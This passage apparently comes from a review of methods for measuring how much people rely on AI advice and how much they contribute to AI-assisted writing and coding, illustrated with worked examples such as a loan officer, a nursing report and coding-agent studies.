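automation bias = M ÷ (N − M) × (N − K) ÷ K.

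For the loan officer, this is 6 ÷ 94 × 96 ÷ 4 = 1.53. A value above 1 means the AI misled her more often than she resisted it, which is the same as an RSR below 0.5. The companion measure for rejecting right advice is 4 ÷ 96 × 84 ÷ 16 = 0.22, and a value below 1 corresponds to a RAIR above 0.5. RAIR and RSR seem the better choice. Casolin and colleagues concluded that the two pairs measure the same effects, and they chose RAIR and RSR because these are easier to interpret.

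For advice on a quantity, such as a price or a headcount, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|.

If an analyst first thinks a region is short 4,000 nurses, the AI estimates 6,000 and she settles on 5,000, the weight is 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the AI's estimate equals her own. An average of 0.5 could come from people who all move halfway to the AI's estimate or from a group in which half adopt it and half ignore it. Like the switch fraction, the weight doesn't show whether moving was a good idea. If the true shortage is 4,200, the analyst moved much too far.

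### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR show what kinds of mistake someone made, but they don't provide a realistic target. To score perfectly on both, the officer would have to know who was right in every disagreement, which she can't because some defaults are bad luck. Guo and colleagues set a target that she could in principle reach, then split her shortfall into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the part caused by following it in the wrong cases. The calculation has five steps.

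**1. Reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. For the officer, it is 22 ÷ 30, or 73%.

**2. Rational baseline.** This is the score of someone who must choose one source for all 100 cases and picks the better one. The officer alone gets 70 right and the AI gets 80, so the baseline is 80.

**3. Rational benchmark.** The benchmark is the number of right answers an ideal decision-maker would get if she saw what the officer sees and also knew how often the officer and the AI are each right about each type of application. In this example, 18 of the 30 disagreements concern salaried applicants, where the AI is right in 16, and 12 concern self-employed applicants, where it is right in only four. The ideal decision-maker can tell the two types apart from the file, so she follows the AI on the salaried applicants and the officer on the self-employed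 ones. That yields 16 + 8 = 24 right answers, plus the 60 on which the officer and the AI were both right, so the benchmark is 84. She follows the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. The benchmark is four answers above the baseline, which is the most that combining the officer and the AI could add.

**4. Benchmark at the person's own reliance level.** Suppose the ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI 22 times, as the officer did, but can choose where. She would follow it on the 18 salaried applicants and on four self-employed ones. For a self-employed applicant, the AI has a one-third chance of being right and the officer has a two-thirds chance, so following the AI on those four gives 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 fewer right answers on average. The score is 84 − 4/3, or about 82.7.

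**5. The two losses.** Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at own level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (84 − 82.7) ÷ 4 = 1/3

discrimination loss = (benchmark at own level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (82.7 − 80) ÷ 4 = 2/3

The two add up to 1 because the officer's score was no better than the baseline, so she got none of the possible gain.

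Her supervisor might see that she followed the AI in 73% of disagreements when 60% was appropriate, and tell her to rely on it less. That advice would address only the smaller part of the problem and could easily make her results worse. If she dropped four of her 22 switches at random, she would reach the appropriate level. But 16 of the 22 had been improvements, so she would lose about 2.9 right answers, regain about 1.1 and finish with roughly 78 right answers. She would recover the third that is due to over-reliance only if the four switches she dropped all involved self-employed applicants.

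It would be more helpful to tell her to follow the AI on salaried applicants and her own judgment on self-employed ones. Suppose 14 of her 22 switches were in the 18 disagreements about salaried applicants, and the other eight were in the 12 about self-employed ones. Then she relied on the AI too little in the first group and too much in the second, although her overall rate suggests only over-reliance. If she followed this advice, she would get the full 84.

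Guo and colleagues measure losses by the value of the decisions instead of by how often the person sided with the AI. If the person and the AI are equally good at some group of cases, following the AI there more often than an ideal decision-maker would doesn't make the decisions worse, so the reliance loss is zero. The same method can handle mistakes that differ in severity. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as a lost customer, the bank can measure decisions in money instead of right answers, though the appropriate level of reliance may then be quite different.

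The third step is the weak point, because the benchmark depends on which differences between cases the person could have noticed and learned from. If the officer could not tell salaried from self-employed applicants, the benchmark would be 80, the same as the baseline, and there would be no possible gain for the officer to miss. If every application counts as its own type, the ideal decision-maker picks the right side in all 30 disagreements. The benchmark then rises to 90 and four fifths of the shortfall counts as discrimination loss, although much of it is luck that nobody could have foreseen.

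Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate two bounds. The upper bound treats the outcome of every case as knowable, as in the last example. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, work out the better choice for each group and check that the result holds in data they had set aside. Someone applying the method at work also has to decide how to group cases, and should probably use a few groups that staff already recognise.

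### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments. They used the upper bound for their main results and reached the same conclusions with the lower bound.

The first experiment, by Lai and Tan, also concerned fake hotel reviews. Participants saw the AI's verdict alone, with one of several explanations, or with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people did better and accepted more advice when they got more information from the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their answers, so the experiment had almost no room to show people improving on the AI. Their method also showed that people who saw important words highlighted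 and people who saw the AI's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but the second group was better at choosing when to follow the AI.

Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from the American law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either alone, with or without explanations. Explanations didn't improve the results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. They had achieved only a small part of the possible gain, and nearly all of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A designer who acted on the original suspicion would have tried to lower people's trust in the AI. Guo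 and colleagues instead suggest explanations that help people recognise the kinds of question on which the AI tends to fail.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and others answered before seeing it and then revised their answers. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found a smaller reliance loss among those who answered first but a slightly larger discrimination loss, although one sentence in their appendix reports the opposite effect on reliance loss. If the main text is right, answering first improved how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at choosing when to follow it.

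The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this pattern. Adding written explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people with explanations overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They followed the AI somewhat more, and their scores rose because it was right three quarters of the time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) warns that two interface changes can raise accuracy equally, one by making people override the AI more often and the other by making them override it less. Only the first gain is evidence that people are catching the AI's mistakes, and the second would turn into a loss if the AI got worse.

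### Small numbers and missing answers

All these measures need a lot of data. The officer's RSR of 0.4 comes from just ten cases. If she has a stable tendency to keep her right answers, its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Her RAIR, from 20 cases, could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To halve these ranges, the bank would need about four times as many applications.

Most experiments give each person far fewer cases. In the bird experiment, people's first answers were right about 60% of the time, so with 12 photographs a typical participant would have had around three cases that counted towards RAIR and three towards RSR. A single answer could move either score by a third. The standard deviation of RAIR across participants was 30 to 37 percentage points, and much of that may be noise. Such scores can be good enough to compare groups of 70 people, but not to tell one person that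 she over-relies on the AI.

Pooling everyone's cases solves the problem of small numbers, but it gives people who make more mistakes at first more influence on the pooled RAIR and less on the pooled RSR. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two people, one who never switches to right advice and one who always does. If each makes one mistake at first, the pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the one who always switches makes two, it rises to 2/3, although neither person treats advice any differently. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate the scores for each person and then average them, entering 50% for anyone who never had a relevant disagreement. That does little harm to a group average, but in a report on one employee it is better to leave the score blank, because the 50% would not be based on anything the employee did.

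The measures also require known right answers, which some kinds of work don't provide. The bank in the example used old loans because it can't find out whether new applicants it turns down would have repaid. A hospital may never find out whether a patient it sent home was ill. A report or a legal brief may have no single right answer to compare with. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed avoided these problems by using tasks with a fixed answer, and nearly half of the 22 used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Most also measured reliance in one-off sessions, so they show little about how it changes as someone gets to know an AI over months.

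### How recording a first answer changes behaviour

The two-stage procedure, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, also changes how much they rely on that advice. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and having worked through the case, they have more to weigh against the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they answered first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research that found experts who answer first are also less likely to use advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. So the procedure will tend to make over-reliance look rarer, and under-reliance more common, than they are in everyday work.

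Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real jobs, nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice. They prefer to study people under those conditions and to sort decisions into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. The loan officer followed right advice 76 times and rejected it four times, and she followed wrong advice 16 times and rejected it four times. These counts are enough to calculate her accuracy, agreement fraction and traditional over-reliance rate, but RAIR, RSR and Guo and colleagues' losses also require knowing what she would have answered alone.

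An organisation could get some of both by asking for a first answer in a random tenth of cases and letting people work normally on the rest. The traditional over-reliance rate doesn't require first answers, so the organisation could compare it between the two sets of cases to estimate how much asking for a first answer changed people's behaviour.

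## Estimating a person's contribution from the finished text or code

There is no first answer to compare with the analyst's nursing report, and her manager may have only the finished text, perhaps with the AI's draft and her prompt. Several measures are meant to estimate a person's contribution from these materials. They are practical to run on thousands of documents, but they detect wording or predictability, which can differ a lot from contribution.

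### Counting words and lines

The simplest measure is the share of the final words that the person wrote. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays that students wrote with ChatGPT, calculates it as

human contribution ratio = (HA − HD) ÷ [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)],

where HA is the number of words the student added, HD the number of her own words she deleted, GP the number she pasted from ChatGPT and GD the number of those she deleted. If she pastes 1,000 words, deletes 200 of them and writes 200 of her own, the ratio is 200 ÷ (200 + 800), or 20%. Most of the essays were close to one extreme or the other, almost all the student's words or almost all ChatGPT's.

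This ratio doesn't count the work of cutting bad material. A second ratio in the dataset therefore divides the student's additions and deletions by everyone's, which in the example gives 400 ÷ 1,400, or 29%. It requires a record of the editing, and a student could raise it by deleting good paragraphs. The amount of editing is also a poor guide to the work involved. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports that studies of people correcting machine translations consistently found that a small change can take a lot of judgement and a large one can be mechanical.

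*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, measures contribution with two numbers, retention and intervention. Retention is the share of the AI draft's content that remains in the final version, and intervention is the share of the final version that has no counterpart in the draft. Suppose an AI drafts 50 sentences, and the experts keep 45 and add 45 of their own. Retention is 90% and intervention is 50%. Both numbers are needed to see that the experts used nearly all of the AI's work and still wrote half of the document.

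Software companies often report the share of code that AI wrote. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that such a figure depends on what is counted, such as whether it includes scripts that are run once and thrown away, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in speed. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces Google's rising figure to two statements by its chief executive, neither with a published method. The figure tripled between the two statements, which could mean that AI use tripled or that Google had begun to count more kinds of code. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because programmers mix AI code with their own and often don't mark it, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026)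 notes.

Even an exact count of the lines a person wrote would leave out most of what people do when they work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. An expert could therefore seem to contribute less than a novice when contribution is measured by share of lines.

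### Similarity to the AI's text

Word counts work badly when people rewrite the AI's text instead of pasting it. The alternative is to measure how similar the final text is to the AI's. The Jaccard coefficient, for example, is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the AI writes "Nurses leave because shifts are too long" and a person changes it to "Nurses quit because their shifts are long". The two sentences share five of nine distinct words, so the coefficient is 0.56. "Long shifts are not why nurses leave" gets the same score against the AI's sentence, although it has the opposite meaning.

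Other measures compare meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This can detect a paraphrase, but it also gives a high score to any two texts on the same topic.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) deals with this problem by measuring how similar people's writing is to an AI's when they haven't seen the AI's text. Forty-seven people read a short story by O. Henry about two old friends, one now a policeman and the other a wanted man. Each participant then did two tasks, judging whether the wanted man had been wise to keep a twenty-year-old appointment and rewriting the last scene from the policeman's point of view. Everyone had an AI's suggestion for one task and none for the other. The suggestion was a complete answer for the judgment task and a five-point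 outline for the scene.

For each task, the researchers scored every response against the same suggestion, whether or not the writer had seen it. The table gives the average scores and marks statistically significant differences with an asterisk.

| Similarity of | Analysis, no AI | Analysis, with AI | Scene, no AI | Scene, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (Jaccard) | 0.104 | 0.128* | 0.082 | 0.087 |
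| Structure (words and their grammatical roles) | 0.035 | 0.061* | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147* | 0.011 | 0.036* |

Texts by people who had seen the AI's answer scored 0.707 for similarity in meaning to it, but texts by people who had never seen it scored 0.670, because they were answering the same question about the same story. Only the difference of 0.037 could be due to the AI, and even that may be chance. Without this baseline, the 0.707 would look like evidence that the AI had supplied most of the argument.

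Even where the AI had a clear effect, the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 74% chance that a random person who saw the AI's analysis would have a higher word overlap than one who didn't. For meaning, the figure is about 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. These measures can show that a suggestion influenced a group, but they are weak evidence of whether it influenced a particular writer.

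Similarity measures also seem to miss the influence of ideas. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion, 22 for the scene and 15 for the analysis, yet similarity barely rose for the scene. Most of the 37 said the suggestion gave them direction, and only ten mentioned wording. An outline can evidently shape a story without leaving many of its own words in it. The experiment can't show whether the outline or the creative task explains the smaller rise in similarity, because the two always went together.

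Similarity also does not show over-reliance. The researchers had made sure that the suggestions contained no mistakes, and they call what they measured "adoption". Welzel and Vincent later built an editor that shows writers these scores as they work, but a writer who wants to sound like the AI could use it to rely on the AI more.

### How much of the text the prompt explains

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask how much of the AI's output someone could have predicted from the person's input. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so with logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. If x is the person's input and y is the output, then

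I(y) = −log p(y) is the total surprisal of the output without the input,

I(y | x) = −log p(y | x) is its surprisal when the model has the input, and

φ = I(x; y) ÷ I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x).

The score φ is thus the share of the surprisal that the input removes. Suppose the output is "Hospitals need cheaper childcare" and the model gives its words these (invented) probabilities:

| Word | No prompt | "Write about the nursing shortage" | "Argue that childcare costs drive nurses out" |
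|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| need | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| cheaper | 1/256 (8 bits) | 1/256 (8 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| childcare | 1/128 (7 bits) | 1/128 (7 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| **Total** | 24 bits | 20 bits | 8 bits |

The vague prompt scores (24 − 20) ÷ 24, or 17%. The specific one scores (24 − 8) ÷ 24, or 67%, because it included the idea of childcare.

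To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents. They had AIs polish the full text or write a new text from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. Scores were highest for polishing and fell in the order listed. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) repeated the test on 30 news articles and got averages of 0.846 for polishing, 0.708 for a summary, 0.536 for a title and 0.488 for a subject.

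The order is sensible, but the last number is too high, since someone who types a subject of about four words and receives a whole article has hardly contributed half of it. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, identify the likely cause, which is that the formula compares the prompt with no prompt at all. Merely asking for a news article makes the output much more predictable, so even a minimal request gets a lot of credit. The score can rank prompts for similar texts, but one shouldn't read it as a percentage of the work.

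Human judges agreed with the measure's ranking in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts. The pairs included only texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the figure doesn't cover closer pairs. The judges were also told to define human contribution as the share of the output's information that came from the input. This is the measure's own definition, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is right.

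Amin and colleagues found that the score is easy to inflate by adding random codes and made-up details, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to the prompt. They added eight of these to a request that otherwise gave only a title, and told the AI to include them in the article. With one model, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, higher than the score for supplying a summary of the article. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but almost certain with it, so it gets nearly the full score. In their example, an article with 400 units of surprisal scores 0.40, and a list of codes with 100 units scores 0.95. Together they score 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, although the codes add nothing to the article.

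The result also depends on which prompt the evaluator has. For one model, the articles with codes averaged 0.85 when the evaluator had the full prompt and 0.15 when it had the same prompt without the codes. This could matter even when nobody cheats, because a company's software may add instructions and documents that the user never wrote, and an evaluator with the complete record would credit them to the user.

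Xie and colleagues offer another version for cases where the prompt is missing. It estimates the least that a person must have supplied, by assuming that the unknown prompt made the text about as predictable as AI text usually is:

minimum contribution = 1 − b ÷ average surprisal per token,

where b is a constant for each model, about 0.79 bits for the one they used most. A text averaging 1.58 bits per token scores 50%. Random characters average around 8.7 bits and would score over 90%, so this version rewards unusual text whether or not it is any good.

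### What the AI would have written anyway

Sharma and colleagues propose a better baseline, borrowed from a baseball statistic that compares a player with the replacement a team could easily get. They compare a text with what an AI writes from the task description alone. The method has four steps:

1. An AI writes a reference article from the task description, such as a headline.
2. It extracts the facts from both the reference and the article under test.
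3. It rewrites each article from its facts, and the method measures how surprising each rewrite is to a model that has only the task description.
4. It deletes facts and repeats the comparison until the article under test is no more surprising than the reference. The score is the share of facts it had to delete.

Newspaper articles by people had a median score of 0.7, and AI articles had a median of 0. Wording has less influence because the method scores only rewrites. The results hardly changed when the researchers had an AI translate the human articles into German or Korean and back. AI text looked somewhat more original than it was when another program had paraphrased it or when it came from a different AI.

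The method measures how unusual the content is, which isn't quite the same as how much a person contributed. School essays scored lower than news, probably because they contain fewer little-known facts, but a pupil may have thought hard to reach a common argument. An invented statistic would presumably raise the author's score if it was surprising enough.

Detectors of AI text estimate whether an AI worded a text or how much of it an AI edited, so even a perfect detector would not show whose ideas the text contains. Sharma and colleagues describe a reviewer who finds a gap in a paper's proof, an unfair comparison, a missing reference and an unstated assumption, and then has an AI write these up as a review. A detector would probably flag the review, even though the reviewer did the part that matters. It would also flag a review that she wrote in her own language and had an AI translate. Someone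 who put an AI's criticisms in his own words might not be flagged.

### Three articles that test the measures

Suppose three people each hand in a 1,000-word article on the nursing shortage, in exactly the words an AI produced.

- A ward nurse typed 25 words. They said that nurses with small children leave because no nursery opens at night, and that the hospital should run one. The AI built the article around this.
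- A trainee pasted in a 1,000-word article that another chatbot had written and asked the AI to polish it.
- An editor typed only "the nursing shortage". She then spent four hours checking every line against hospital data, found no mistakes and changed nothing.

The nurse supplied the decisive idea, the editor made the article safe to publish, and the trainee did almost nothing. The scores below for the information measure are based on the assumption that these articles would give results similar to those for the 30 news articles. The scores for value over language model are rough expectations.

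| Measure | Nurse | Trainee | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words by the person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity to the AI's text | complete | complete | complete |
| Information measure | perhaps 50–70% | about 85% | about 49% |
| Value over language model | above 0 | about 0, or a little more | about 0 |
| Perfect AI detector | AI | AI | AI |

Word share and similarity correctly give the trainee no credit, but only because they give no one any credit. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism, that methods for tracing who wrote which passage do not identify who introduced the goals and requirements the text had to meet.

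The information measure gives the nurse some credit but scores the trainee far higher, because his prompt predicts almost every word of the output. Value over language model handles these two cases best. It could still undervalue the nurse, since her idea might account for only one or two of the article's facts. It would also have credited the trainee for a colleague's original research if he had pasted that instead of a chatbot's article.

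Any formula that uses only the text and the prompt must give the editor the same score whether she checked the article for four hours or accepted the same text in four seconds. Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the same evidence fits one history in which the person's contribution was 0 and another in which it was 0.8, any score will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. A better model can improve the estimate of which history is more common, but it can't determine which one happened in a particular case.

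### How people assign credit

According to research reviewed in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), people judge creative contribution by originality, effort and control as well as amount. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company about imaginary writing projects. Half the employees had an AI partner and half had a human colleague. They rated each kind of help on a scale from −3 (I am the sole author) to +3 (my partner is the sole author).

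Participants gave a partner more credit for contributing content than form, with averages of −1.03 and −1.94. They thought an AI that added new ideas should be a secondary author (−1.03), while one that wrote a few sentences should only be acknowledged (−1.74). They also gave more credit for larger contributions, and considered an AI that wrote everything the primary author (2.05). An AI received more credit for writing a complete text unasked (2.48) than on request (1.85).

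For most kinds of help, the AI got less credit than a colleague who did the same. A colleague who wrote the whole text averaged 2.70, which counts as sole authorship. *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 602 people about different degrees of AI help with writing. According to the summary in *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), the more help writers had, the less authorship and responsibility people assigned to them, and this did not depend entirely on whether the help came from a human or an AI.

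These judgements suggest that a single percentage leaves out much of what people care about, though they aren't a good standard for a supervisor. Participants in the first survey thought that an AI that found and corrected factual errors deserved only an acknowledgement (−1.95), and that a colleague who did the same deserved little more. Correcting errors may not make someone an author, but it can be the most valuable thing a person does with an AI's draft.

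People's own accounts of what they contributed can also be unreliable. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) cites studies in which writers were far less likely to disclose or credit help from an AI than help from a person. Even honest writers may get it wrong, since *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it.

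Credit is also separate from responsibility. A peer reviewer can be responsible for a judgement that an AI largely formed, which *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) calls "responsibility without ownership". The paper recommends deciding which judgements need a clear human owner instead of dividing up the finished work. For the nursing report, that would mean naming who is responsible for the recommendations and who is responsible for the references, however much of the text each of them wrote.

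## Estimating a person's contribution from a record of the work

The editor who spent four hours checking an AI's article and a person who accepted it in four seconds would hand in the same text from the same prompt, but a record of the work would show the editor going back and forth between the article and the hospital data. Chat logs contain the prompts and the AI's replies. Edit histories and keystroke logs show when each passage entered the document and whether the writer typed or pasted it. Screen recordings also show what the person had open, and coding agents' logs list the files an agent read, changed and tested. One can try to work out from these records who planned, carried out and checked the work.

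### Planning, execution and checking

Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in records of coding-agent sessions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. Claude attributed about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it) to people. Anthropic acknowledges that these attributions are hard to verify because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Every decision also counts equally, so someone who made the only decision that mattered could still get a low share.

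Records also preserve work that was later deleted or replaced. Eleven of the 77 students in *NIRVANA* handed in essays that were, on average, only 9% their own words, yet they had done 64% of the recorded adding and deleting. Many of them had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it and pasted the result over the original. Another 14 students, whose essays were 1% their own words, had done only 6% of the editing. A teacher with only the essays could hardly have told the two groups apart.

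The share of code an agent wrote may not show how much a developer relied on it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. The agent wrote more than 99% of the final code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%. Developers in that 25% still used the agent, for example to find bugs or explain existing code, so they may have relied on it heavily. When the agent wrote nearly everything, developers kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the agent's code was better suited to the task or that the developers checked it less carefully.

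Checking is the easiest part of the record to misread, because people often ask the AI to do it. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the prompts and screens of ten experienced developers as they added features to an unfamiliar web application, then asked them to explain what they had built. One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding and admitted not looking at any files. Almost 30% of their prompts asked the agent to check its work, so counting such requests would have made this developer look careful. The five developers who understood their work least asked for checks in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for the other five. With ten people, this difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to count a person's own checks separately from those they ask the AI to do.

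Agents' logs can at least show when nobody checked the work. *Soei* (2026), a study of 45 coding-agent sessions, estimates that 23.4% of the episodes in which code changed (range 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any independent verification after the last edit. Official records of who did what are cruder. According to GitHub's documentation, quoted in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), its Copilot agent is listed as the author of the changes it makes and the person who started the task as co-author, so someone who typed one sentence gets the same credit as someone who designed the whole feature.

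### How the offloading score works

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to reduce a record to one number, the estimated fraction of the steps a person would have needed without the AI that its use saved. The calculation goes like this:

1. Software records the person's clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots. Language models describe what is happening and group it into steps, such as "edit the page layout" or "test the timer". The number of steps is n.
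2. A language model marks the steps in which the person used the AI.
3. For each marked step, the model writes out the steps an average user would have taken to reach the same result without the AI, in about the same detail as the rest of the record.
4. Those steps replace the marked ones, which gives a longer imaginary record of m steps. The score is (m − n) ÷ m.

Suppose a developer's recording has 12 steps, eight she did alone and four with the AI. The model estimates that those four would have taken an average user 12 steps. Then m = 8 + 12 = 20, and her score is (20 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.4.

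This score can distinguish the editor from the person who accepted the article unread. If an average writer would have needed 41 steps to write the article, the person who accepted it in one step scores (41 − 1) ÷ 41, or 0.98. If the editor also took 60 steps to check it, those steps are added to both counts, and she scores (101 − 61) ÷ 101, or 0.40. But 60 useless steps would give her the same score. The developer in the first example could lower her score from 0.40 to 0.29 by clicking around for eight more steps, since these add eight to both n and m.

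Two sets of labels make the number easier to interpret. One describes what the person handed over: planning, execution, feedback (such as working out why a test failed) or coordination. The other describes whether the person reused the output directly, adapted it, questioned it or rejected it. The model's labels matched those of human annotators in about four cases out of five, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The label "rejected" is somewhat misleading, because the model is instructed to use it whenever later steps show no clear trace of the output. A developer who read an explanation, understood it and moved on could therefore be counted as having rejected it.

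### One hour against four

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to each build one of four small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half the developers had one hour and half had four hours. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores.

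| Average | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code from the AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The share of time spent with the AI and the number of exchanges with it didn't differ significantly either. According to the labels, developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They also handed over execution more often and planning less often.

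It is less clear that the score is better than simpler measures. The one-hour group's share of AI code was about three times as high as the other group's, and in a larger study that difference might well have been significant. The share of steps that involved the AI also separated the groups, at 16.4% against 9.7% (p = 0.03), and calculating it doesn't require imagining how the work would have gone without the AI. Including the imagined steps may still improve the measure, since they distinguish a step that saved an hour from one that saved a minute, but this experiment doesn't show an improvement.

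The groups also overlapped a lot. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random developer with one hour would outscore a random developer with four about 71% of the time. That difference is enough to compare two versions of a tool, but a supervisor couldn't conclude much from one developer's score.

Developers' own impressions agreed somewhat with the score. Those with higher scores tended to feel less ownership of the finished program (a correlation of −0.37) and to say the AI had done more of the thinking (0.23). Trust was almost unrelated to the score (−0.07), perhaps because nearly everyone trusted their tools.

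### Whether a high score means over-reliance

A high score means that the AI saved a lot of work, which is normally why people use one. Deciding whether this is over-reliance requires a standard, and Padmakumar and colleagues used how well developers understood their own programs. Each developer answered ten questions about how their program worked, such as how it stored its data. A language model compared the answers with the code and graded them from 0 for incorrect to 1 for fully correct. An average of 0.33, the grade for a partially correct answer, counted as sufficient understanding.

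The evidence that the score predicts poor understanding is weak. Its correlation with recall, treated as pass or fail with a cutoff of 0.33, was −0.145 among 40 people. That result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.44 to +0.17, so there may be no link.

The correlation reached −0.440 only after Padmakumar and colleagues excluded the 30% of users who had moderate to high scores and also knew their programs well. These users contradict the claim, and excluding them would make almost any data seem to support it. If two bell-shaped measures are unrelated, removing the 30% of people who are above a certain level on both produces a correlation of about −0.34 among the rest.

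The excluded users may really differ from the others. Of the 11 who answered the survey, five said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described planning back and forth with it to avoid being limited to "one line of thinking". Among the users with high scores and poor recall, four of seven said they could have done the work themselves and had used the AI out of habit or to save time. Interviews showed that some of them hadn't known that certain features were in their programs, or had asked for a "typical" version of a feature and never looked at what they got. People who use an AI to learn plausibly understand more of the result than people who use it to finish sooner. But fewer than half of the excluded users gave a reason of that kind, and the researchers defined the group after seeing the results.

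Padmakumar and colleagues also propose a cut-off above which a score would indicate over-reliance, for use when nobody has tested the person's understanding. But the cut-off doesn't apply to people like those they set aside, and identifying such people means testing their understanding. One of those set aside scored 0.65 and still knew the program well enough. It makes sense to treat a high score as a reason to ask the developer a few questions about the code, or to give one of the other tests of understanding.

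The lowest scores also need careful interpretation. Two developers in the low-reliance group said in interviews that they hadn't known what their tools could do and would have used them more if they had. A manager could have mistaken this gap in their training for independence and praised them for it.

### Where the offloading score can go wrong

The comparison with an average user is the most serious problem for judging individuals. If the developer with 12 steps is an expert who would have needed only six steps for the part she did with the AI, her score should be 0.14 instead of 0.40. A beginner who would have needed 32 should get 0.70. The users who couldn't have built a feature at all have no true value of m, because without the AI they would have learned how to do it first or given up. Padmakumar and colleagues chose the average user partly because one recording gives little evidence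 of what someone can do alone. A company with years of an employee's earlier work could perhaps make a better estimate.

Steps also differ in effort. Saving eight searches for a file gets the same score as saving eight stages in the design of a database. The length of a step depends on where the software divides the recording, and thinking that leaves no trace on the screen doesn't count as a step.

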